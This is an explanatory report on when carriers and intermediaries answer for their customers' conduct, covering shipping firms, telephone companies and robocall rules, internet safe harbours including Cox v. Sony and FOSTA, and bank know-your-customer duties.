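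The FedEx trial began in June 2016 without a jury. It was supposed to last seven weeks, but prosecutors dropped all charges on the fourth or fifth day. Judge Breyer called the defendants "factually innocent" and said they had lacked criminal intent. Courthouse News' *FedEx Ducks Illicit Drug-Shipment Case* reports that he said this because FedEx had repeatedly asked officials to identify customers who were shipping illegally so that it could stop collecting their packages, and the DEA had been "unwilling or incapable" of identifying them.

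Breyer's remarks do not give carriers a general right to ignore warnings. He was deciding whether FedEx had joined a criminal conspiracy, which requires intent, and he spoke after opening statements and only brief testimony. Under the hazardous-materials rules, a civil penalty requires only that a reasonable carrier would have known the relevant facts. No federal rule applied that standard to FedEx's pharmacy customers, so prosecutors had to prove intent, which is much harder, with evidence of general warnings.

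### Cigarettes and a promise to check

New York had more success against UPS, partly because the company had already promised to look for cigarette shipments. In 2005 UPS signed an agreement with the state's attorney general to stop delivering cigarettes to consumers and to audit any shipper it had a reasonable basis to believe might be sending them. Each violation carried a $1,000 penalty.

New York State and New York City sued UPS in 2015 for shipping untaxed cigarettes from shops on Native American reservations. After a trial, a federal judge found in 2017 that UPS had failed to act on clear warning signs and ordered it to pay about $247 million. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2019 but reduced the total to about $97.6 million.

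UPS's agreement stated in advance what should prompt a check for cigarettes and the penalty for failing to make one. No rule had done this for pills. Cigarettes were also easier to police, because federal and state laws already restricted their delivery to consumers and an auditor who opened a carton would recognize them immediately. The case gives companies a reason to be careful about voluntary promises, since the agreement became part of the case against UPS.

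### Containers at sea

Container lines depend even more on the shipper's word, because customers usually pack and seal the containers and a large ship carries thousands. Dangerous goods cost more to send and some lines refuse certain kinds, which tempts shippers to describe them as harmless goods. A mislabelled load of batteries or charcoal can start a fire that a small crew cannot put out. The National Cargo Bureau, a non-profit inspection organisation, opened about 500 containers and reported in 2020 that 55% had at least one fault, such as badly secured cargo, wrong warning signs or a false description.

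Under the U.S. Carriage of Goods by Sea Act of 1936, a shipper is liable for damage from dangerous goods that the carrier did not knowingly agree to take. In a 2002 case about a chemical that caught fire on a container ship, a federal appeals court held that this applies even if the shipper did not know the goods were dangerous. In the 1872 case, Parrot had to bear his own loss because neither he nor Wells, Fargo was at fault. Strict liability for the shipper avoids that result, if the shipper can be found and has the money to pay.

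A ship fire can cost far more than a small exporter could pay, so the lines also try to prevent fires. In September 2025 their trade body, the World Shipping Council, launched a shared screening programme that lines with more than 70% of the world's container capacity had already joined. Software searches booking details for suspicious words and trading patterns and alerts the line, which can question the shipper or inspect the container. For example, a battery exporter that suddenly books a container of "household goods" might trigger an alert. This lets the lines check whether declarations are plausible without opening every container. It may also expose them to more liability, since a line that ignores an alert will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything.

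### Liability, cost and honest shippers

Being a carrier did not settle whether the company was liable in any of these cases. Wells, Fargo won because it had no warning, and Breyer refused to let FedEx rely on its carrier status, though he later called the company innocent. Carriers' position was clearest where a rule or agreement specified in advance what they could trust and what should make them look further. FedEx had no such rule for pharmacies and was under indictment for two years.

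The reliance rule places little burden on honest shippers, who only have to describe their goods accurately. The air cargo rules burden them much more. The known-shipper requirement keeps a new business's goods off passenger planes until the business is in the database, however harmless the goods are. Small forwarders, which made up 80% of forwarding companies but handled only 20% of the cargo, would mostly have found the certified programme too expensive to join, according to the TSA and an industry official whom GAO interviewed. They could pay an independent firm to screen their cargo or leave the screening to the airline. Larger companies could spread the cost of a screening machine over many more boxes.

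Some of the burden came from keeping old checks after adding new ones. Once every box on a passenger plane had to pass physical screening, the case for also excluding unknown shippers weakened. A 2017 bill in Congress would have required the TSA to review the known-shipper rules and consider abolishing them.

A duty based on suspicion can hurt a legitimate business, such as a pharmacy. FedEx's lawyer, Cristina Arguedas, objected to the government's theory that the company should have stopped serving any pharmacy under investigation, even one that later obtained a state licence and a DEA registration (Courthouse News). She also told Breyer that FedEx had the authority to open packages but would not do so to invade someone's medical privacy. If carriers had to refuse every customer under suspicion, they would be punishing businesses before any court or regulator had decided they had done anything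 wrong. FedEx had asked for a list of names from the DEA, which would have left that decision with the government.

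## When does a telephone company answer for its customers' calls?

A telephone company in the United States is generally not liable when a customer slanders someone over its lines, and federal law forbids it to listen in at random for slander. It does have duties about who its customers are and how they use the network. Those duties have grown quickly since 2019, mainly because of robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated voice.

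### Transmission without change

Under the Communications Act, a company counts as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service". The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* defines this as offering the public, for a fee, transmission of information the customer chooses, between points the customer chooses, "without change in the form or content". It defines an "information service" as offering customers a capability for doing things with information, such as storing, transforming or retrieving it. A company that offers only an information service is not a common carrier.

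A phone call from Ohio to Maine is telecommunications. The network converts the caller's voice into digital packets and back, but the words arrive unchanged, and the Act disregards processing that only runs the network. If the company also translated the call into Spanish and emailed the other party a summary, that extra service would change both form and content. An AI agent that writes the message is even further from plain transmission.

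### Broadband's changing label

Common carriers under the Communications Act have the usual duties on price and equal treatment, and must also let other carriers connect to their networks. Net neutrality rules stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could impose these rules only on common carriers, so the dispute was about whether broadband met the Act's definition of a common carrier service.

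For almost 20 years after Congress defined information services and telecommunications services in 1996, the FCC treated internet access as an information service. It reclassified access as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2018 and restored it in 2024, as the presidency changed hands. Courts upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders, even though the orders contradicted each other, because the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024.

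Judges then had to find the best reading of the statute themselves. On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's 2024 order and held that broadband is an information service (*In re MCP No. 185*). The FCC had argued that broadband companies only connect people to Netflix or Google, which supply the information service. The court relied on the statute's words "offering of a capability", which it read to cover a company that lets customers retrieve information stored by someone else, even if the company does not process information itself. Broadband fits that reading because a customer can use it to fetch a film from Netflix's servers.

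The FCC objected that this would turn telephone service into an information service too, since a caller also retrieves information from whoever picks up. The judges answered that "information" in the statute means knowledge in a form that can be stored, such as text or data. A caller creates sound by speaking, and the telephone company only passes it on. The distinction is less clear for voicemail and recorded menus, which the FCC pointed to, because callers there deal with stored data over an ordinary telephone line.

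The same wire can also fall under either definition. In 1998 the FCC classified DSL, an early kind of fast data line, as telecommunications because the phone company only moved data between points the customer chose. Customers then usually bought internet access separately from a different company. The court held that once one company sold the line and the access together, the whole package was an information service.

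Four public interest groups that had defended the 2024 order decided in August 2025 not to appeal. *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports that they expect to raise the issue in a later case, because the ruling conflicts with decisions of two other appeals courts. State net neutrality laws remain in force, but the federal government is offering states broadband money on the condition that they stop enforcing those laws. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California took $1.4 billion on those terms in November to connect 270,000 people. The state says it will keep its law and is challenging the terms.

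When broadband companies lost carrier status, they no longer had a federal duty to treat traffic alike. Their protection from liability for what customers send comes from separate internet safe harbours, so the change did not remove it.

### The bishop and the recorded messages

Much of telephone companies' protection from defamation claims comes from a dispute inside a church, which reached the New York Appellate Division in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co* (1973). Anyone who dialled a telephone subscriber named Jackson heard recorded messages accusing the presiding bishop of the Church of God in Christ in Western New York of adultery and other scandals. The bishop sued the telephone company for libel. The trial judge dismissed the case without letting the jury decide it, but the Appellate Division disagreed.

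In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, restored the dismissal and adopted the opinion of the judge who had dissented below. Judge Gabrielli, concurring, wrote that Jackson had published the libel, and that leasing him the equipment did not make the company a co-publisher, "whether it had notice" of his use or not. He compared the company to businesses that lease out office machines. Nobody would seriously blame those businesses for a libel made on their machines, even though, unlike a public utility, they are free to choose their customers.

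Notice made no difference in *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, whereas a carrier that knew its box contained nitroglycerine would have lost its protection under the Supreme Court's 1872 rule. A possible reason is that a clerk can recognise a leaking box but cannot tell whether an accusation is true. The dissent pointed out that two ministers who knew the bishop testified that they had believed the messages, and that he conceded many of the details were accurate. If notice had been enough, the company's safest response to any complaint would have been to disconnect the person complained about.

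The protection does not automatically extend to companies that store what they pass on. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), an English court treated an internet provider as a publisher of the discussion-group postings it redistributed to its users. A case note on *Anderson v New York Telephone Co* lists *Godfrey* among the later cases that cited *Anderson*.

### Listening to calls, and cutting off bookmakers

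Congress has also limited how much a telephone company can find out about its customers' calls. Under section 2511 of the U.S. Code (2023), its employees may intercept or use a call in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to provide the service or to protect the company's own rights and property, for example by investigating someone who is stealing service. But a company that offers voice service to the public may use "service observing or random monitoring" only to check that the equipment and the service work properly, so it may sample calls for static but not for fraud.

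The ban on random monitoring covers "wire" communications, meaning those that carry a human voice. It doesn't cover email and other data services, but their providers still need a lawful ground to intercept messages. USENIX's lecture slide on the statute, *System Operator Privileges*, notes that phone companies are more restricted than internet providers.

Gambling law, by contrast, can require a telephone company to cut off a customer. Section 1084(d) of the federal criminal code, part of the Wire Act of 1961, applies when a federal, state or local police agency tells a common carrier in writing that someone is using its facilities, or will use them, to send illegal gambling information across state lines. The carrier must then refuse or end the service after giving the subscriber reasonable notice. It owes no damages for obeying, and the subscriber can ask a court to restore the line.

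If police in New Jersey write to a carrier that a line in a barber's shop is taking illegal bets from Pennsylvania, the carrier warns the barber and disconnects him. It does not have to listen to the line or decide whether the police are right. FedEx similarly wanted a list of names from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which has the power to investigate. An innocent barber still loses his telephone until he wins in court, because the police don't need a judge's approval to send the letter.

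Officials have had trouble extending this rule to the internet. In 2009 Minnesota used it to tell 11 telephone and internet companies to block about 200 gambling websites. A trade group representing online gambling businesses sued, and the state withdrew the notices within a few months. The rule applies to common carriers and the facilities they furnish, terms that fit awkwardly when an internet company's customer visits a website on a foreign server.

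### Robocalls

A single computer can place thousands of calls an hour at almost no cost and display any number as the caller's. For years the FCC treated call blocking by carriers as a likely breach of their duty to complete calls. In 2017 it began letting carriers block calls that could not be genuine, such as those from unassigned numbers.

Congress went further in the TRACED Act of 2019, which told the FCC to require caller-ID authentication on internet-based phone networks by June 2021. Under the system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the displayed number. A B means it knows the customer but cannot confirm the number, and a C means only that the call entered the network through that company. The company at the other end checks the signature before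 the phone rings. The grade concerns the number, so a scammer who rents a real number can get an A.

The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. Every voice provider must now file a plan in it for keeping illegal calls off its network, and other companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that isn't listed. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings. It also describes the two duties that come closest to requiring telephone companies to police calls. A company where calls start must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep its customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. Every company must also take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the providers that hand it calls are not sending a high volume of illegal ones.

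The FCC applies these duties to any service that fits the TRACED Act's broad definition of voice service, whether or not the company is a common carrier. The duties are compatible with the ban on random monitoring, since a company can check a customer's identity, calling volume and numbers without listening to calls. When someone reports a scam call, investigators can trace it by asking each company in the chain which company handed it the call, until they reach the one where it started. Each company must answer within 24 hours.

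### The Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party official who was not involved. The calls entered the network through Lingo Telecom, which had given them the top grade, A.

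The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for the false label, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), Lingo had failed to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures and so applied incorrect grades to the calls. The FCC did not have to show that Lingo knew about the fake voice. In the settlement, Lingo agreed to collect proof of each business customer's legal name, address and registration, and to verify the customer's commercial presence, for example through a website or shop front. Such checks would discourage callers who want to stay anonymous, but a registered marketing firm with a real website could pass them and still send calls that fake a president's voice.

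### Cutting providers off

The FCC's strongest sanction is removal from the database, because other companies must then stop accepting the provider's calls. In December 2024 it told about 2,400 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay, and in August 2025 it removed about 1,200 at once. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The FCC removed the eight providers in its title on 13 November 2026 for failing to answer repeated requests to trace suspicious calls, and other companies had two days to block all their calls. In October the FCC ordered companies to block Digital Solutions, which had neither dealt with suspected illegal calls nor corrected its filing (Keith, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*, 2026).

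Most of these removals were for defective paperwork, so the total is a poor measure of how many criminals the FCC has stopped. Removal affects all of a provider's customers, including a dentist's office that uses it to confirm appointments. A dishonest operator can return under a new company name, though the FCC's July 2026 proposals include ways to keep removed providers out.

### Did illegal calls fall?

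YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, a drop of about 10%. Its count includes lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell much more, from about 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. Part of that fall probably reflects a real improvement for the people being called, since phones now silence or label many suspicious calls, but people may also have given up complaining.

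But Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) concludes that the measures reduced some kinds of faked caller ID without stopping scam calls, especially those from overseas or through chains of resold numbers. The FCC cites an estimate that calling scams cost victims $850 million a year. In November 2026, when 49 attorneys general suggested improvements to the database, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still put illegal robocalls in the billions each month.

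Figures on lawful calls blocked by mistake are much scarcer. Phone companies and their contractors hold the records, and a caller may not be able to tell a blocked call from one that nobody answered. FCC rules require companies that block calls to provide a contact for complaints about errors. Banks worry about mistaken blocking because a genuine fraud alert, like a scam call, is automated, unexpected and about money. ABA Banking Journal's *FCC proposes strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association supported the July proposals but urged the FCC not to impair banks' communications with their customers.

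### How much checking is enough?

The know-your-customer rule lets each company choose its method, which makes it hard to know when a company has done enough. In February 2025 the FCC proposed to fine Telnyx, an internet phone company, about $4.5 million, or $2,500 for each of 1,797 calls, over two accounts whose users had posed as an FCC fraud team. Telnyx objected that the FCC had never explained what reasonable checks looked like, according to the National Law Review (2026).

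In April 2026 the FCC proposed a more specific rule that would require phone companies to collect and verify a new customer's name, physical address and government identification number before starting service. Companies that did not would face penalties for each illegal call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) reports that the FCC is also considering a safe harbour for companies that use effective automated checks. The International Center for Law & Economics supports the aim but argues that the question is how to pursue it, since the existing rule already requires effective measures and gives companies flexibility.

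Per-call penalties match the fine to the harm, but they make a mistake about one customer very expensive. At the rate proposed for Telnyx, a customer who placed 100,000 illegal calls in an afternoon could cost the phone company $250 million. A company facing that risk has good reason to turn away a small new business that wants to make many calls, even if the business has the right documents. Households that cannot produce the required identification might not get a phone either. The FCC has asked for comments on privacy and on whether prepaid phones need a different standard.

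## What do the internet safe harbours ask in return for protection?

Internet safe harbours are laws that protect online businesses from liability, often only if they meet certain conditions. Section 512 of the US copyright statute covers copyright infringement, and section 230 of the Communications Act covers most other claims about what users post. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind. A service can qualify under any of the three without searching everything that passes through it, but the laws differ in what it must do after a complaint.

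### Copyright and the repeat infringer

Congress passed section 512 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Internet companies feared ruinous damages for their users' copying, and copyright owners wanted a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets separate conditions for a conduit, which passes on what others send, and a host, which stores it.

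A conduit owes no damages if it meets five conditions. Someone else must start the transmission. An automatic process must carry it out, and the company may not select the material. The company may not choose the recipients, except as an automatic response to another person's request. Any copy it makes must be inaccessible to anyone but the intended recipients and last no longer than the transmission needs. The content must arrive unmodified. An internet provider that carries a pirated song from one customer to another meets all five conditions. It would lose this protection if its software edited the song or picked extra people to receive it.

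A host loses its protection if it knows that particular material infringes copyright and does not remove it quickly, if it ignores facts that make infringement obvious, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also respond to complaints. If a wedding photographer finds her picture on a florist's website, she can send the hosting company a notice that identifies the picture and the page, and the company takes the picture down and tells the florist. If the florist had bought a licence, he can send a counter-notice, and the company must restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer sues. Companies that only provide internet access don't have to handle these notices. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that by the time such a company hears of an illegal download,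 there is nothing left to take down.

Conduits and hosts must both have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell customers about it and reasonably implement it. The statute doesn't define a repeat infringer or say how many complaints are enough.

Neither has to monitor its service or look for infringement. According to Ochoa, courts have concluded that a host has to remove material only if it knows that specific material is infringing. A video site that knows only that many of its clips are pirated can wait for notices. It also doesn't have to check who its customers are. A copyright owner can get a subpoena for an alleged infringer's identity, but the company only has to hand over information it already has.

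### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 began with two lawsuits over online discussion boards. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it, much as a bookshop would be. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was the publisher of a user's accusations against a brokerage firm because it removed offensive posts from its boards. A company that moderated its boards was therefore in a worse legal position than one that did not.

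Congress reversed that result in 1996. Under section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Unlike section 512, section 230 has no notice procedure and no condition about repeat offenders.

A federal appeals court decided in 1997 that an online service keeps its protection even after it receives a complaint. An anonymous America Online user had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about the advertisement. Zeran received death threats, complained to the company, and sued it for being slow to remove the posts and failing to stop new ones. The court thought that if companies were liable after notice, they would have good reason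 to delete anything that anybody complained about. In the bishop's case, New York's highest court had also protected the telephone company regardless of notice, but because it held that the company had not published the recordings.

A service loses the protection for content it helps create. Under section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of that information. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this to Roommates.com, a roommate-matching website. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched people on the answers. The court held that section 230 did not protect the site from a housing discrimination claim over those questions or the matching, but did protect it for what users wrote in an open comments box. It is unsettled whether an AI model's output is somebody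 else's information under this test.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. Federal prosecutors could charge a website much as they charged FedEx.

### The European version

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) replaced similar liability rules from a directive of 2000. Keller and Barata, in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, describe how the Act kept the older law's structure and added duties that depend on the type of service. A "mere conduit" is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, select who receives it, or select or modify the information. Taylor Wessing's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2022) lists wireless access points and virtual private networks among the examples. These conditions for a conduit closely resemble those in section 512, but they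 apply to every kind of illegal content.

A host keeps its protection if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it removes the content quickly once it knows. In a claim for damages, a host can also lose its protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Hosts must provide an easy way to report content electronically. A report gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could see from it that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes a customer's material must tell the customer why. Larger online platforms must also offer that customer an appeal, suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content, and temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones.

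If a post falsely accuses a dentist of working drunk and includes a photograph he took, an American host can leave the accusation up however often he complains, and his remedy is to sue the author. But the host will lose its protection from copyright liability for the photograph if it ignores a proper notice about it. A European host has to consider both complaints, though it may be unable to tell whether the accusation is true, in which case his complaint might not give it actual knowledge that the accusation is illegal.

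The Act forbids EU member states to impose a general obligation to monitor what services transmit or store, or to look actively for illegal activity. Courts and authorities can still issue orders about specific content. In 2019, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical to an unlawful insult against an Austrian politician. They could also order it to remove equivalent posts if Facebook did not have to assess them itself. Services do not lose their protection just because they search voluntarily.

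The European Union's ban on general monitoring does not prevent know-your-customer duties for sellers. Online marketplaces, apart from small ones, must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment account details before the trader can sell to consumers, and must make their best efforts to check that the information is reliable.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners used a company called MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying of songs to particular internet addresses. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

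Cox used a graduated response to infringement notices. It warned a subscriber after the second notice, then cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices it could end the service. Cox maintained that the system stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The comparison resembles the prosecutors' argument about FedEx's credit department, but it proves less, because Cox knew when a bill was unpaid but could not tell from a notice who in a household had copied the song.

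Cox could not use the section 512 safe harbour, because a court had ruled it out for those years in an earlier case. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each. The jury accepted Sony's claims of contributory liability, for continuing to serve subscribers whom Cox knew to be infringing, and vicarious liability, which requires a direct profit from the infringement and the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had not profited directly from the copying, and it threw out the award. It upheld contributory liability, holding that it was enough to supply a product to someone the supplier knew was using it to infringe.

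The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. A service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and knowing about the infringement does not prove that intent.

The opinion leaves two ways to prove it. The copyright owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts. In 2005 the Court let such a claim go ahead against Grokster, whose file-sharing software was marketed as a tool for copying music and films. Alternatively, the owner can show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself benefited from that rule in 1984, when film studios sued it over the Betamax video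 recorder. Selling the machine was lawful because viewers could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later. Cox met neither test, because it had discouraged copying and internet access has many lawful uses.

Sony objected that the safe harbour would be pointless if access providers were not otherwise liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences and no new liability. Under the DMCA, failing to qualify for the safe harbour also does not count against a company's other defences.

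Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had closed off other grounds of liability without good reason. The Grokster decision had expressly left room for fault-based common-law rules, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought the majority had destroyed the incentive Congress created in section 512. In her example, a customer tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him one without fear of liability. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that such a rule would leave the safe harbour with no function.

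She still voted for Cox because the notices gave it so little information. A notice identified a connection, but the person using it could be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own. An agent provider usually knows which account gave an instruction and what the instruction was, so her reasoning would help it much less.

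The decision weakens the repeat-infringer condition most for access providers, which now risk little by ignoring it. Hosts have more reason to comply, since they keep the infringing copies on their own machines and may have more control over them. Vicarious liability was not before the Court. Stohr (2026), in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, reported on what the ruling could mean for a similar music industry suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon. Ochoa predicts that defendants will try to extend the ruling to trademark cases, and Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes over AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it. The ruling interprets copyright law, however, so it does not decide an ordinary negligence claim like the one the 5,000 firms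 might bring over the forged toner invoices.

### Aiding and abetting

The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view in a terrorism case, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and ISIS claimed the attack. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows claims against those who aid and abet terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove its accounts, and recommended its posts to users.

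All nine justices rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their recommendation software matched its posts to interested users in the same way as other content. Thomas, who also wrote this opinion, compared the platforms to mobile phone companies, which are not normally considered to aid drug deals arranged by phone. He added that the family had identified no legal duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illegal purposes.

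The Court left open cases in which a company provides a service in an unusual way or supplies something especially dangerous. In Gonzalez v. Google, decided the same day, the justices declined to say whether section 230 covers recommendations, because the claim seemed to fail anyway after this decision.

In 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to gun manufacturers that Mexico had sued over weapons reaching drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with. Sotomayor drew on both cases in Cox and thought that specific knowledge could be enough to infer intent. Her example was a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone.

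Under these decisions, a general-purpose service has considerable protection in the United States even when no safe harbour applies. A duty to look for wrongdoers would have to come mainly from legislation, such as the TRACED Act's rules for telephone companies.

### How many takedown notices are wrong?

Section 512 makes it much safer for a host to remove material than to leave it up. A host that removes something in good faith is generally not liable to its customer, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as it follows the counter-notice procedure. The person who complains must swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. A customer who objects must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must agree to be sued in a federal court.

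The best evidence on mistaken takedown requests comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). Researchers and law students checked by hand a random sample drawn from more than 108 million requests sent over six months, most of them asking Google to remove search results. All the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own. If that rate held for the whole set, about 4.5 million requests targeted the wrong material. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the material. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

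A separate sample covered requests about Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses. Of those requests, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without her requests, the share raising serious questions falls to a little over a third, which suggests that people make at least as many mistakes as automated systems do.

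A questionable request may still be valid, since a court might reject a fair use defence or accept a badly written notice. The sample is weighted heavily towards Google, which helped fund the work, although Urban and colleagues report that no funder influenced the methods or saw the results early. The findings don't show how often hosts removed lawful material, but they do show that a notice is weak evidence of wrongdoing when senders have little to lose by being mistaken.

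Counter-notices did not correct the errors. The samples contained no sign of anyone using them, and the companies interviewed called the procedure impractical. Most of those companies received few notices and had employees read them. Those that received huge numbers processed them automatically, and some went beyond the law by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller companies feared that courts and copyright owners would come to expect the same of them, which they could not afford.

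### What followed FOSTA

In 2018 Congress cut back section 230 for the first time. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) exposed online services to some state prosecutions and civil claims over sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the service's contribution to sex trafficking.

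Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill, saying it could not risk all its other services over a tool that some people might misuse. Most of those ads came from people looking for a date. A massage therapist in Oregon who had advertised on the site for years joined a constitutional challenge after Craigslist blocked his ads. Nobody seems to have counted the lawful posts and websites that disappeared. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, since some lost the websites they had used to find customers and had to work on the street.

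Prosecutors made little use of the new crime. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021 they had brought one case under its aggravated provision, against the owner of cityxguide.com. Courts had ordered no restitution and awarded no damages under it, and had dismissed the one claim for damages. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new, and that prosecutors already had success with racketeering and money laundering charges. GAO counted at least 11 federal cases against operators of platforms like cityxguide.com from 2014 to 2020. In Filter's *Federal Watchdog*, GAO's Gretta Goodwin said it might be premature, after three years, to call the law useless to prosecutors.

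Investigations became harder in the same period. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. Many operators of similar sites moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, and customers spread across smaller sites and social media. A 2019 FBI document described a significant drop in the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site well, and the company had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas requests to foreign companies could take months or years.

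GAO concluded that it could not separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law. Craigslist's decision to close its personal ads is easier to attribute to the law, because it came two weeks before the seizure. Similar displacement had happened earlier, when buyers and sellers moved to Backpage after state attorneys general pressed Craigslist to drop its adult section in 2010.

In 2023, five years after Craigslist removed its personal ads, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA against the constitutional challenge that the massage therapist had joined. The court read the new crime narrowly, so that it covers operators who aid and abet prostitution but not those who only discuss it or advocate legalizing it.

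## What happened when banks and payment firms had to know their customers?

A website protected by a safe harbour can usually wait for complaints before it acts, but a bank in the United States must look for wrongdoing itself under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks have no general duty to serve, so they may turn away customers who look risky or would cost too much to monitor, unless anti-discrimination laws forbid it. They have done this to whole groups of lawful customers.

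### From opening an account to a secret report

Suppose the man in case A, who emails 5,000 firms forged invoices for toner, opens a business account to collect the money. Under the rules described in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the bank must first collect and verify his name, address, date of birth and tax number. If he trades through a company, the bank must also find out who owns or controls the company. Then it has to understand what the account is for. He says he sells office supplies and expects about 20 payments a month. The bank uses such answers to give the account a risk rating, which determines how closely the bank monitors it.

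In the third week 600 payments of $380 arrive from firms in 30 states, and he wires most of the money abroad. At a small bank an employee might notice this in a daily list of transactions, while larger banks use software that raises an alert. An investigator then compares the payments with what the customer said at the start and decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank generally must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong, so a bank isn't excused if it fails to notice an obvious pattern. Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious.

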